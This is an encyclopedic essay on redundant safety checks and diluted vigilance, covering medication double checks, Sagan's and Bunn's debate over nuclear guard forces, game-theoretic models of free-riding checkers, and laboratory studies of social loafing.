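# Redundant safety checks and diluted vigilance

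## What a second check is supposed to add, and how people can undo it

A redundant check repeats a check that someone has already made, or will make later, on the same thing. Hospitals, banks, airlines, nuclear sites and AI developers use redundant checks, most often by asking a second person to look over the first person's work. For example, a nurse draws a dose of insulin into a syringe and asks a colleague to compare the syringe with the order before the injection. If the nurse has drawn up too much, the colleague has a chance to notice.

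The arrangement may also change how the two nurses work. A nurse who knows that a colleague will check the syringe may read the order a little less closely, and the colleague, knowing that a competent nurse prepared the dose, may only glance at it. Diluted vigilance is a drop in a checker's care caused by the existence of other checks. Whether the extra check is still worth having depends partly on how much care people lose. Accidents alone rarely settle this. When a wrong dose gets past both nurses, each may have relied on the other, but they may equally have misread the same confusing label, in which case the label needs to be improved.

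### Why engineers trust redundancy

Suppose each of two checkers misses a given fault with probability *m*. If the chance that one misses it is the same whether or not the other does, their misses are independent, and both miss it with probability *m*². In the nursing example in Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026), if one nurse misses one error in 20, two nurses miss one in 400 and three miss one in 8,000. Much of the appeal is that no nurse has to get better at the job.

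Engineers use the same multiplication for machines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about redundancy, describes a component with a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period. Two such components, if they are independent, both fail with probability 0.00000001. Whether the backup runs all the time, like an airliner's engines, or sits idle until something fails, like an emergency generator, the engineer has shown a ten-thousandfold improvement without a laboratory test. For Downer, this matters as much as the improvement itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows each safety-critical part of an airliner no more than one failure in a billion hours of use, a rate too low for any practical test to confirm directly.

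Downer traces the idea to a computing problem: how to build a dependable machine out of thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting whatever answer the majority gave. Take three machines, each wrong with probability η. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is 3η² − 2η³. Three machines that each err 10% of the time therefore give a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time, plus whatever errors the vote-counting device adds. (Two nurses do not vote. One objection is enough to stop the dose, hence the simpler *m*².)

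Without independence, von Neumann's bound is 3η, or 30% in this example, which does not guarantee any improvement. He also conceded that a constant error rate for each component was "an unrealistic assumption", since a component's chance of failing could change with its history and surroundings. He was writing about idealised neurons, but a nurse's chance of making an error could change in the same way.

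The political scientist Martin Landau brought the argument to public administration in 1969 in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He thought government offices could gain in the same way. He argued that arithmetic increases in redundancy bring geometric increases in reliability, so the cost may be quite manageable (reproduced in the blog Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). His second argument, which does not depend on the multiplication, was that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in the same blog's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

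Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) objects that the theory concerns purely technical systems and that nothing in the literature supports applying it to people. The second claim is too strong, since Landau applied the theory to organisations made of people. The first has force, because a hydraulic pump pushes just as hard when a second pump sits beside it, while a person may try less hard when someone else is also checking. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) made a similar complaint that earlier work on overlapping agencies had taken their behaviour as given, and he modelled agents who can choose their own effort. When people choose their effort, *m* may differ between a person who checks alone and the same person in a pair. If it does, squaring the figure for the lone checker gives the wrong answer.

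### How much care the checkers can lose

The answer can be wrong and the second check still useful. Suppose a lone checker finds a share *d* of the faults; this is the checker's detection rate, equal to 1 − *m*. Suppose also that each of two checkers, knowing about the other, relaxes and finds only a smaller share *e*. If their misses are independent, the pair misses (1 − *e*)² of the faults, where a lone checker would have missed 1 − *d*. The pair does worse than one person only when (1 − *e*)² is larger than 1 − *d*, which is to say when

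*e* < 1 − √(1 − *d*).

Suppose a nurse checking alone catches 90% of faults. Two nurses would miss more faults than that one nurse only if each caught less than about 68%, because each would then miss more than about 32%, the square root of 0.1. If each nurse's detection rate falls only from 90% to 80%, the pair misses 4% of faults. That is four times the 1% they would miss if both stayed at 90%, but less than half the 10% that one careful nurse would miss.

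| A lone checker finds | Two checkers find, if neither relaxes | Each of the two can fall to, before the pair does worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 78% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% |

The fewer faults people catch alone, the more their detection rate can drop in a pair before the pair does worse than one person working alone. For people who find half the faults alone, the rate can drop by about two-fifths, while for people who find 99%, it can drop by only about a tenth. So people can check much less carefully in pairs and the pairs can still catch more faults than single checkers do.

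The two checkers may relax by different amounts. The pair does worse than a lone checker only if (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) exceeds 1 − *d*, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the pair's separate detection rates and *d* is the lone checker's. This cannot happen while either checker does as well as a lone one, because the other can only add detections. If *d* is 0.9 and one checker's rate drops to 0.5, the other's must stay above 0.8 for the pair to do better than a lone checker.

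The rule counts only missed faults, but a check also takes time. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital and found that each double check took 6.4 minutes on average. If a second nurse lowers the rate of missed faults by only a fraction of a percentage point, the double check may not be worth that time.

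### Other ways for two checks to fall short

Two checks can find fewer errors than multiplying their miss rates would predict, even without dilution. Dilution occurs when a checker eases off because they believe a colleague will look or already has. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, calls this "social shirking", and psychologists have measured a related drop in effort, social loafing, when people work collectively instead of alone. Unlike other causes of missed errors, dilution would go away if the checker believed that nobody else was going to look.

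A common-mode failure is a single cause that defeats several checks at once, and it can happen without anyone being careless. Downer describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too big for the system to handle and shut down. An identical backup took over, produced the same number and shut down a few milliseconds later. Something similar can happen when people do the checking. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed drug label. A second nurse will rarely repeat the first nurse's slip but may well misread the same label, however carefully she looks.

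Even a small share of faults that would fool anyone greatly reduces what a second check adds. Suppose that 5% of all faults are of this kind, and that a lone nurse still finds 90% overall. Two nurses who each check as carefully as they would alone then miss about 5.3% of faults, instead of the 1% they would miss without shared blind spots, and a third nurse lowers the figure only to about 5.0%. Each nurse's detection rate can also fall only to about 73%, rather than 68%, before the pair does worse than one nurse alone. So a pair may perform badly with no dilution at all, and a given amount of dilution does more harm where the checkers share weaknesses.

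A check is independent if the checker has neither seen nor heard the other checker's result, and primed if the checker already knows it. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects to see five units, and people tend to see what they expect. Most double checks were primed in the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied. Of 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double check, 3,296 received a primed check and only 36 an independent one; the rest had an incomplete check or none.

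There is some dispute about whether "independent" is a good term. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label. They think independence makes sense for a count or a calculation, since a second person can count the pills before looking at the first count. But nobody can compare a label with a prescription without reading one of them first, and reading is already a kind of priming. They would drop the word and instead describe how each procedure limits people's tendency to confirm what they expect. Their point about comparisons seems right, but the word is still useful for recording whether one nurse told the other the answer, which an observer on a ward can see.

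Fatigue and boredom are easy to mistake for dilution because they also make the checker pay less attention. Downer notes that watching a stable system for very rare failures can demand an unrealistic tolerance of boredom. Repetition can also reduce attention. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, a nurse wonders why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that has not changed in her last three shifts. Her reason is that the dose was right before, which would apply equally if she worked alone. Pfeiffer and colleagues conflate habit with reliance on others when they write that a double check can become a mindless routine, meaning that people rely on the other check. A routine can also become mindless when someone works alone. ISMP lists habitual checking "with little real appraisal" separately from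 the belief that someone else will catch any mistake. The difference matters to managers because shorter shifts or more varied work might cure boredom but would not reduce reliance on a colleague.

### Who relies on whom

In a parallel check, two people check the same thing at the same time, while in a sequential check, one starts after the other has finished. Timing alone does not make checks independent. In the read-back procedure that Pfeiffer and colleagues describe, one nurse reads the prescription aloud while the other compares it with the label, and then they swap roles. This check is parallel but not independent, because each nurse hears what the other reads. When a pharmacist and then a nurse calculate a chemotherapy dose, their checks are sequential, but they are independent if the nurse does the calculation before seeing the pharmacist's answer.

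When one check follows another, either checker may rely too much on the other. The earlier checker may ease off because a later check is coming. Lean Blog reports that the author Karen Martin has caught herself being less diligent with a manuscript because her editor will read it next, though one person's experience doesn't show how common the habit is. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* appears to address the same habit, because it makes all staff responsible for checking their own work before passing it on, even when an independent second check comes next. The later checker may ease off because someone has already looked, and ISMP includes excessive trust in the person whose work is under review among the common themes in failed double checks.

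Standard calculations leave out the earlier person's reliance on the second check. ISMP reckons that a second check that detects 95% of errors, the top of the range in the studies it cites, cuts an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This assumes that the nurse who prepares the dose works the same way whether or not a colleague checks it. If she relaxes and her error rate doubles to 20%, the final rate is 1%, still a tenth of what it would be with no second check. No amount of carelessness on her part could cancel out a check that good. But if the colleague finds only one error in five, a rise in the first nurse's error rate from 10% to 12.5% is enough to wipe out the gain. The danger therefore arises when the later check is weak but the earlier worker believes it is strong.

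The first checker is also the better subject for measuring dilution. A second checker who misses a fault may have relied on the first, or the first checker's answer may have primed them, and an observer will struggle to tell which. The first checker has no earlier answer to be primed by. If the same people find fewer faults when they know a second check will follow than when they know none will, on similar material and at a similar point in the shift, they are most likely relying on the second check.

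## Nuclear guards and Sagan's case against adding more of them

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to tighten security, and experts testifying to Congress called for more guards and patrols. A new guard is partly a redundant check, because others already watch the same fence. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. He writes that officials need to show they are doing something after a disaster, and that adding guards is the simplest and most tempting response even when nobody is sure what went wrong.

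Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, one of several published replies, points out that Sagan's article is a warning and leaves open whether more guards would bring a substantial benefit. Sagan did not say that guard forces should stay the same size.

Sagan describes three ways redundancy can backfire. One is social shirking. Another is common-mode error, in which an added component causes a failure that disables all the others. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because of the extra safety. Only shirking is diluted vigilance, but any of the three could make a site with more guards less secure.

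### New causes of failure and new risks

Sagan explains common-mode error with the example of a jumbo jet's engines, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights, an aircraft with one engine crashes once in 1,000 flights. With two engines the rate is about 0.8 in 1,000, almost all of it from destructive failures, because two harmless failures on the same flight are very rare. With three engines it is 1.2, and with four it is 1.6. The second engine therefore makes the aircraft safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than an aircraft with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis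 when it put two engines on the 777.

The danger can be hard to see in advance. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from an earlier book by Sagan. During the Cold War, the United States relied on a radar base at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that, if the base went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the base and its backup would have gone silent together, and commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

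At a guarded site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Each recruit adds a small chance of hiring one. Bunn replies that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards should make little difference. A larger force can also put two people on every critical task, as the US already does when it handles nuclear weapons. Bunn's comparison works for a gun battle, but a guard who switches off an alarm or passes on the patrol schedule could do as much harm to a force of 20 as to a force of five. Such cases seem to be rare, though. *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), mentions only a few serious ones in the US nuclear industry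 and credits strict screening of staff.

Sagan's simplest example of overcompensation is the childproof cap on aspirin bottles. He cites research finding that laws requiring the caps led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His longest example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather caused two O-rings, the seals in a booster rocket joint, to fail. The night before, four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, at first supported a postponement but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup ring. In Sagan's view, having a backup led the managers to support a launch in conditions they would otherwise have avoided.

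The sociologist Diane Vaughan had attributed the same decision to NASA's procedures, under which risky launches had over time become acceptable unless someone could prove that they were extremely unsafe. Sagan objects that she does not explain why the engineers and managers followed the rules that night instead of asking for more time. The two accounts may be compatible, since the backup ring could have helped make the launch look acceptable under the rules. In either case the managers were not shirking. They worked hard on the first ring but assumed that the backup would work. One of them recalled "spending all of our time figuring out the probability of the primary seating", that is, whether the first ring would seal.

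### The evidence for shirking

Sagan thinks engineers overlook shirking because they apply a theory of machines to organisations, whose members know they have backups. He calls this a "translation problem". It explains why people might shirk, but we need cases or measurements to learn how often they do, and by how much.

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, another reply to Sagan, describes two pilots who had to identify some helicopters. The second pilot was there to confirm the identification independently, but he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The case is useful because it includes what each man believed about the other, which accident accounts often leave out. Each pilot clearly relied on the other, although neither was necessarily lazy.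 The procedure failed because the second pilot did not say that he lacked a clear view, and his partner did not ask.

The other proposed cases are less clear. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, discuss an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia. Operators moved a dangerous chemical into a standby tank without knowing that the tank had a heating blanket, which came on as soon as the chemical arrived. They saw no need to check the temperature gauges. Some warning systems also failed, and the tank blew up. Benoît and Dubra suggest that the operators skipped the gauges partly because they knew an accident would require many other safeguards to fail as well. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the operators did not know about the heater and so had little reason to watch the temperature, with or without alarms.

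Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently resulted from switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman thinks that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the fault. But if one person working alone would have found it half the time, 100 independent reviewers would do worse only if each was careless enough to find it less than 0.7% of the time. It is more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot, or that few of them ever looked at the switches.

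### What happens if each guard weakens the others

Since cases could not show the size of the effect, Sagan illustrated it with assumed numbers, which Bunn reports. In this example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each. If their failures are independent, both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the force is 84% effective. With three guards, each is 45% effective and the force is 83% effective. The force's effectiveness then falls steeply, reaching zero at six guards, when each guard's own effectiveness is zero.

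Bunn then assumes that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. Two guards are now 64% effective each, close to the earlier 60%, but each further guard lowers individual effectiveness by less than the one before, because the 15% is taken from a smaller number. The force is more than 90% effective with three to seven guards and peaks at about 92% with five. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force is 99% effective with five guards and stays above 99% at every larger size Bunn plots.

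He also models a case in which adding guards at first makes each one more effective. A single guard at a large site is 10% effective. Each added guard raises everyone's effectiveness by a fifth until there are ten, after which each further addition lowers it by 5%. With nine guards, each is 43% effective and the force as a whole is more than 99% effective.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% | Each improves up to ten guards, then declines |
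|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bunn says that the 15% curve never collapses, which is true up to the 15 guards on his chart. But if the same loss continued, 30 guards would each be less than 1% effective, and the force only about 18% effective. A force's effectiveness must eventually fall if each added guard makes every guard less effective by a fixed share. How well a large force performs therefore depends on whether each guard's effectiveness levels off above zero. If it does, adding enough guards makes the force close to 100% effective, as long as their failures are independent.

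Bunn prefers his curves because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, so people with security experience evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first handful. This counts against a collapse at six guards, but it is weak evidence about smaller losses, because managers could easily fail to notice them, and Sagan complains that managers like to add guards whether or not it helps. Bunn concedes that nobody has published data on the real curve, and that its shape may differ between facilities and countries.

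### What an "effective" guard force means

The percentages in the table don't account for the size of the attack. A force that would almost certainly defeat three well-armed attackers might lose badly to ten. Bunn therefore doubts that a single score capped at 100% is the right measure, since guards who add almost nothing against a small attack may be decisive against a larger one. Regulators address this by specifying a design basis threat, the number and capability of attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The NRC raised this threat for power plants in April 2003. The details are classified, but Bunn cites reports that the new number of attackers was still far smaller than the four teams of four or five hijackers on 11 September.

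The engineer's formula for redundancy may also not apply to repelling an attack. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's argument in *How a System Backfires*. An earlier version of that paper summarises a reply by Apostolakis, who doubts that extra guards are redundant, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Any one guard can notice an intruder and raise the alarm, so the others are backups for that task. But if it takes five guards to repel an attack, none of the first five is a backup for another.

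Having more guards may also make each one braver. Bunn cites interviews by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, in which guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They expected their colleagues to run too. Guards who thought they could win would be more likely to stay, so adding guards could raise each guard's effectiveness from close to zero.

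Rapid expansion can also make guards less effective in ways that don't involve shirking. Managers may rush background checks and training, hold down pay to cover the cost, or get more guards on duty by making existing ones work longer hours. Bunn found some evidence, from interviews and other information, that all of this had happened at some US plants after 2001. If security fell after a plant doubled its force, its managers would have to rule out fatigue and poor training before concluding that the guards were relying on one another.

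Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected more broadly that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Using the service record of engines on large airliners, he divided related failures into those in which one failure causes another and those in which an outside cause produces several at once. The exploding engine belongs to the first group, and a power cut that stops two pumps would belong to the second. Shirking fits neither group well, because a guard can relax just because a colleague is there, even if the colleague has not failed. So even a correct account of how engines fail together would leave out the part of Sagan's argument that concerns people.

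### A simulated guard force

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, administrators hire more guards when they perceive less security than they want, and their perception lags events by some months. In the equations from the earlier version of the paper, the security needed equals the work of ten fully effective guards. Each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than normal, 60% when it is 50% larger, and a minimum of 55% when it is twice the normal size.

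In the run with shirking alone, security returned to the desired level, and Ghaffarzadegan concludes that shirking makes a guard force inefficient but does not make it backfire by itself. Under the model's equations, though, a small increase in guards can reduce security. Twelve guards at 70% do the work of 8.4, so a manager who had ten good guards and hired two more would make the site less secure. Fifteen guards do the work of nine, and only a force of more than 17 does the work of ten again. The simulated administrators recover the lost security because they keep hiring, but a real manager with a smaller budget might not.

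The recovery also depends on the 55% floor, which Ghaffarzadegan assumes without data. According to the paper, the same pattern appears with other curves as long as effectiveness levels off above zero. Sagan's illustration has no floor, which is why it ends at zero. A floor seems reasonable for a guard at a gate, who will probably notice a truck crashing through it however little attention they are paying, but less reasonable for someone watching a screen for a quiet intruder.

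Shirking did more damage when the simulation also included infiltrators. Managers in the model can supervise only a limited number of guards, and attackers can place their own people in the force more easily once it exceeds that number. With infiltration alone, security rose at first but fell before it reached the target, so the administrators hired more guards, which let in more infiltrators. Adding shirking made the fall worse, because a force of less effective guards has to be larger. The remedy in the simulation was to increase the capacity to supervise guards along with their number. Overcompensation led the administrators to open more risky facilities whenever security looked good, which left them exposed to the next infiltration, but it did not cause a fall by itself.

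### When relaxing is a sensible choice

A checker may have good reasons to ease off. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) supports Sagan with a short economic model in which every checker is selfish and calculating. A team of *n* people watches for a fault that occurs with probability *q*, and each member independently misses it with probability *m*. If all of them miss it, the system crashes and every member incurs a penalty *B*, no matter who was careless. Lowering *m* takes effort, and the effort needed grows without limit as *m* approaches zero. Each person chooses the *m* that minimises the sum of their own expected penalty and effort.

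Consider one checker deciding whether to try slightly harder. The extra effort makes a difference only if there is a fault and everyone else misses it, which happens with probability *qm*ⁿ⁻¹. Let *h*(*m*) stand for the marginal cost of care, meaning the effort it takes to lower *m* by a further small amount, divided by that amount. The checker stops trying harder when the benefit equals the cost:

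*qBm*ⁿ⁻¹ = *h*(*m*).

When another person joins the team, everyone else is less likely to miss the fault, so the same effort brings less benefit. Cheng proves that each member's miss rate always rises as the team grows. This is the free-rider effect, in which people leave others to do the work for something that benefits everyone.

The team as a whole misses the fault only if all its members do, with probability *m*ⁿ. Multiplying both sides of the equation by *m* gives

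*qBm*ⁿ = *m* × *h*(*m*).

The penalty and the fault rate do not change, so the team's miss rate rises and falls with *m* × *h*(*m*). Adding a person raises *m*, so the team improves only if *h*(*m*) falls by a larger percentage than *m* rises. In Cheng's terms, the elasticity of marginal cost with respect to the miss rate must be greater than 1. If allowing 1% more misses reduces the effort needed for further care by more than 1%, a small relaxation saves people a lot of effort, so they relax only a little. If it reduces that effort by less than 1%, they relax so much that the team does worse.

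Cheng gives no numerical example, but one is easy to construct. Let the cost of effort be *k*(1 − *m*)²/2, where *k* measures how tiresome the checking is, and let *x* = *qB*/*k*, the ratio of the stake to the cost. The marginal cost is then *k*(1 − *m*). A lone checker misses a share 1 − *x* of the faults, and each of two checkers misses 1/(1 + *x*). (With this formula a perfect check has a finite cost, which Cheng rules out, but nobody chooses a perfect check if *x* is below 1, and the reasoning is the same.)

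If *x* is 0.8, a lone checker misses 20% of the faults. Two checkers miss 56% each and 31% jointly, so the pair does worse than one person. Three checkers jointly miss 28%, and it takes eight to do better than one. If *x* is 0.5, a lone checker misses 50% and two checkers jointly miss 44%, so the second person helps a little. In this example, adding a second checker makes detection worse when *x* is above about 0.62, meaning that a lone checker would miss less than about 38% of the faults.

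The result depends heavily on the formula for effort. The table compares three formulas, with the stakes set in each case so that a lone checker misses 20%.

| Cost of keeping the miss rate at *m* | Each of two checkers misses | The pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| *k*(1 − *m*)²/2 | 56% | 31% |
| −*k* ln *m* | 45% | 20% |
| *k*(1/*m* − 1) | 34% | 12% |

With the logarithmic cost in the second row, the elasticity is exactly 1 and the size of the team makes no difference, because the checkers relax just enough to cancel the benefit of each new colleague. With the third formula, the burden of care rises so quickly as *m* nears zero that a lone checker stops well short of perfection, and a second person reduces the misses by about two-fifths. If neither checker relaxed, the two would miss only 4% under any of the formulas. Cheng's argument therefore shows that a second check can backfire among selfish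 people, but predicting whether it will at a particular plant requires knowing how burdensome extra care is for the people there.

Benoît and Dubra studied a similar game in which an automatic safeguard must also fail before there is a disaster. They too found that people take less care as the team grows, and also that people take less care when the automatic safeguard improves. In one of their examples, a team of five minimises the risk. By their formula, if the automatic safeguard has already failed, one person misses the problem 25% of the time, two people about 6% and three about 2%. The figure is about 1.7% for four, five or six people, and still below 1.8% for ten. Hiring ten people instead of five therefore wastes the extra wages but adds almost nothing to the risk.

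Adding people clearly increases the risk in the volunteer's dilemma, a simpler game that Benoît and Dubra treat as a special case of their model. Any one person can prevent the disaster for certain by giving up 1 unit of payoff, and if nobody does, everyone loses *D* units. A person alone will always act if *D* is greater than 1. In a group, each person is tempted to leave it to someone else, and in equilibrium they all act with the same probability, which makes acting and waiting equally attractive. If *D* is 10, the chance that nobody acts is 1% in a group of two, 3% in a group of three and nearly 6% in a group of five.

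That game suits a bystander deciding whether to call the police better than a guard watching a fence, because one call is enough. Benoît and Dubra make the same distinction. They expect that a supervisor making minimal effort might still notice a problem, and that one making maximum effort might still miss it. On those assumptions, adding enough supervisors can always bring the risk as low as desired. Cost or technology will limit their number, but the best number is unlikely to be one.

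These models also assume that people care only about the penalty and their own effort. A guard may also want to be good at the job, or fear the embarrassment of sleeping through an intrusion. In Cheng's model, the whole team receives the same penalty, so a careless member is punished no more than the others. The incentive to rely on others is weaker where managers can tell who missed what.

### What security exercises could show

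Computer models already help decide how many guards a site needs, but they were not designed to detect shirking. Bunn describes one, ASSESS, which estimates the chance that a guard force will defeat an attacking force of a given size. Its predictions come from records of past fights between small military units, and in its simulations more guards always do better. The records would include the effect of any slackening by soldiers who had more comrades, but those soldiers knew that an enemy was there, while the guards Sagan worries about may spend years watching for an attack that never comes.

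Exercises come closer to nuclear guards' situation. In a force-on-force test, mock attackers try to break into a real site, and both sides carry non-lethal weapons like those in laser tag. Bunn proposed using these tests to measure how a guard force performs at different sizes. Before 2001, each operating plant had one only about every eight years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. The NRC made the tests more frequent and more realistic after the September 11 attacks.

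The guards know when a test is happening, so they are probably more alert than on an ordinary night and less inclined to leave the watching to others. Researchers may therefore learn from a test how well 20 guards fight compared with ten, but they are likely to underestimate how much the guards shirk. Bunn knew this, and advised researchers to work out in advance which effects the artificial conditions would hide. He also wanted people from outside the guard force to design the exercises, because he thought guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Researchers would learn more about ordinary vigilance from surprise tests, but these are hard to run safely when the guards carry live ammunition.

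## Laboratory experiments on people who share a checking task

Managers of guarded sites can rarely tell whether guards relax because they have colleagues. Researchers can test this more easily in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to two groups, giving both the same task, and telling only one group that somebody else is doing it too. If that group works less hard, the most likely reason is their belief about the other person. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s on simple physical tasks such as shouting, and researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have run them on checking tasks since 2007.

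### Lost effort and lost coordination

The research goes back to a 1913 experiment, described in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, in which Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope alone and in groups. The groups pulled with less force than the sum of their members' individual pulls, and the shortfall grew with the size of the group. This doesn't show that anyone tried less hard, because people who pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions waste some of their strength.

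Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann effect*, separated reduced effort from poor coordination by having people pull on a rope alone while they believed that others were pulling with them. Poor coordination could not reduce their force because nobody else was pulling. People still pulled less hard when they thought that one or two others had joined them, but their effort stayed about the same for imagined groups of three to six.

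The levelling off is relevant to the dispute over guard forces. In Sagan's illustration, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero, while Ghaffarzadegan assumed, without data, that it stops falling at 55%. The rope experiment is weak evidence for such a floor, because a group of six is small and a short pull on a rope is very different from a night watching a fence.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked people to clap and shout, sometimes in pseudo-groups, where they believed they were performing with others but were not. They found a sizable drop in individual effort on top of the losses from poor coordination, and called this drop social loafing.

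*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* later measured effort on more complicated work by counting each person's actions and weighting them by how long such actions usually took. By this measure, people in the largest groups put in roughly 30% less effort than people who worked independently. Because the team members actually worked together, some of the gap may reflect time spent waiting or deciding who should do what.

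John Darley and Bibb Latané had found a related effect in 1968, in people who had no shared task. They staged an emergency and varied how many other people each participant believed were present. Believing that more bystanders were present was enough to make participants less likely to help, and those who did help took longer. Psychologists attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. The result applies only partly to checking, because a checker has to keep looking when nothing appears to be wrong, whereas a bystander already knows that something is wrong and has to decide whether to act.

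### When people loaf and when they try harder

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams statistically combined the existing studies of social loafing in a meta-analysis. They argued that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to help produce something they value. Cheng's model of selfish checkers rests on similar reasoning. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the effects of loafing as moderate overall and lists conditions that strengthen it. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when they expect a partner to do well, when their contribution only repeats someone else's, and when the task seems to have little value.

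Much checking work fits this description. A redundant check repeats a colleague's work by design, and that colleague is usually competent. Most checks find nothing, so the work can seem pointless. The visibility of a checker's contribution varies more. A signature on a form shows who checked, but not how carefully, and a fault that both checkers miss may never be found.

People loaf less on hard tasks, apparently because they think their partner may fail and their own contribution will count. So two radiologists who read the same mammogram should be less prone to loafing than two nurses who compare a label with an order. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that people who think they are better than average are more likely to loaf. Many experienced checkers probably think they are better than average.

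A partner can also make people work harder. In social compensation, a person makes up for a partner who is doing badly by trying harder. In the Köhler effect, named after Otto Köhler, who studied group performance in the 1920s, the weaker member of a group tries harder than they would alone, either to keep up or because the group's result depends on them. Social compensation could easily arise in checking if one checker has seen the other make mistakes. The Köhler effect is less likely because a pair of checkers succeeds if either one finds the fault, and the effect should be strongest where a group can do no better than its weakest member, as when climbers are roped together.

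Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied mainly on laboratory experiments. They review field studies and studies in which people respond to imagined situations, and conclude that people often work harder in groups than alone. *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, by Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, draws partly on 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races. The swimming data show that teamwork can bring out extra effort, but everyone can see how fast each relay swimmer is going. Relays therefore lack one of the main conditions for loafing, and we can learn little from them about people whose individual work nobody sees.

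### Two people monitoring one machine

The first Berlin experiments tested parallel checks of an automated system. In Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), some people believed they were working alone and others believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system. In both studies, those who believed they had a crewmate checked the system less often and were more likely to overlook its failures. Neither study could show whether a pair did better than one person, because people working alone already checked so much that a pair had little room to improve.

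Cymek, Jahn and Manzey set out to make that comparison in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, 35 of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant on a computer and did three tasks at once. They calculated how much of each chemical to order, with ten seconds for each calculation, and opened and closed valves in the right sequence to replace a coolant. They supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers, for example "temperature high", and proposed what to do.

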